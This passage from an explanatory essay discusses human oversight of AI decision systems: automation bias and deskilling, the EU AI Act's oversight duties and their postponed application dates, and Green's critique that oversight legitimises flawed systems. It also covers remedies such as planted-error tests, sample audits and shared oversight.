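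This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between them. Staffing or workload could have changed at the same time. The study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. It also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced.

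Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to seeing marks on the screen and search less carefully when there are none, as the mammogram readers looked less often at cancers that the AI had missed. If so, a few weeks of working without AI might restore the old detection rate, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by following the same doctors for longer and recording where they look.

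If the loss of skill is real, it affects both ways of organising the work. A reviewer who gets worse at the task catches fewer errors, so a check that passes the break-even test in its first month may fail it a year later. Dividing the work may not protect skills either, because people practise only on the cases they receive. Few experiments last long enough to measure this, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 results do not establish what happens to skills over time.

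### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. These rules probably don't cover a consultant asking a chatbot for help with a business case.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law, gives the current wording of the duty. The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much,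 which the article calls automation bias.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness is a modest aim, because warnings achieved little in the experiments. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a regulator could take to mean that they must catch errors in practice. The article sets no minimum share of errors to catch, and does not require anyone to show that the person and the system together do better than the system alone.

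For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, only 4% of false matches get past both, but the pair rejects nearly 10% of true ones. If the second checker just follows the first, the second check adds nothing. Separate verification is important because Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

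None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to come under the rules in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
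| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Those already in use and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company could therefore keep using a recruitment system from 2027 for years without meeting the oversight rules, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated that month. The rest were still in development, so providers did not yet have an official standard for what effective oversight involves.

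### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and objected that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person can then take the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

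The EDPS gives examples that support both objections. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many processed them without a proper review. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help unemployed people should get. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

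These were failures of management more than of psychology. Staff who approve a notice to meet a target may know that it could be wrong, so training them about automation bias would not help. An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS also describes, is consistent with this. About 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

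The strongest reply to Green is that a human check need not replace other safeguards. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot legally excuse a poor system by adding a reviewer. Whether that works depends on enforcement, which has not begun. Removing the reviewer from a flawed system would not improve it, and in the break-even calculation the weaker system gains most from a check. As Green argues, an agency might then be tempted to keep the weak system because the reviewer makes it look tolerable.

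Green argues that an agency wanting to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and evidence before the system goes into use. This moves the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution, but it takes time and money, and a small agency could find it hard to run a good test.

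### Testing and sharing the work of oversight

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still considers human oversight useful if organisations set it up properly. Its guidance, which is not a legal interpretation of the Act, recommends giving reviewers enough time, the authority to disagree without fear of consequences, and training that includes real examples of the system failing. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

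It also recommends outside audits of how people use the system. One such audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its assessment in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask how independent the officers' judgement was. That is a fair question, but to answer it the auditors would need to know what officers did in the cases where VioGén was wrong, which the agreement rate does not show.

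Planted errors would supply such cases, and X-ray security screening already uses them. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fake threats into the images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the operator whether they caught or missed each one. But a weapon is easier to plant convincingly than a wrong assessment of a family, and a fake case of domestic violence could take officers away from a real one.

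An organisation can also check a sample of decisions thoroughly instead of having someone glance at all of them. Suppose a welfare office makes 10,000 decisions a month with a system that is right 98% of the time, and specialists again decide 500 randomly chosen cases, without seeing the system's answers. They should find about ten errors. If the system's accuracy falls to 94%, they should find about 30, and the office would know within a month that something had changed. An official who handles 50 cases would see the errors rise from one to three, and could easily mistake that for chance.

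Checking a sample of cases comes too late for the people in the sample and does not help those outside it. The EDPS also warns that a small sample may miss errors that affect only one group of people, and suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The office would still need a way for people to appeal.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system. Professionals learn to judge difficult cases partly by discussing them with colleagues, and may do this less if an AI always has a confident answer. Developers need to know how people really use their system, and the people its decisions affect can report harms that a reviewer would never see.

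This argument draws on research into how professionals work, and Banks does not test whether such an arrangement catches more errors. The arrangement would help most with problems that no single case reveals, such as a system that consistently underrates one group. But sharing responsibility can also lead to the social loafing described earlier. Someone still needs the power to stop the system. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer must monitor how a high-risk system performs and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights.
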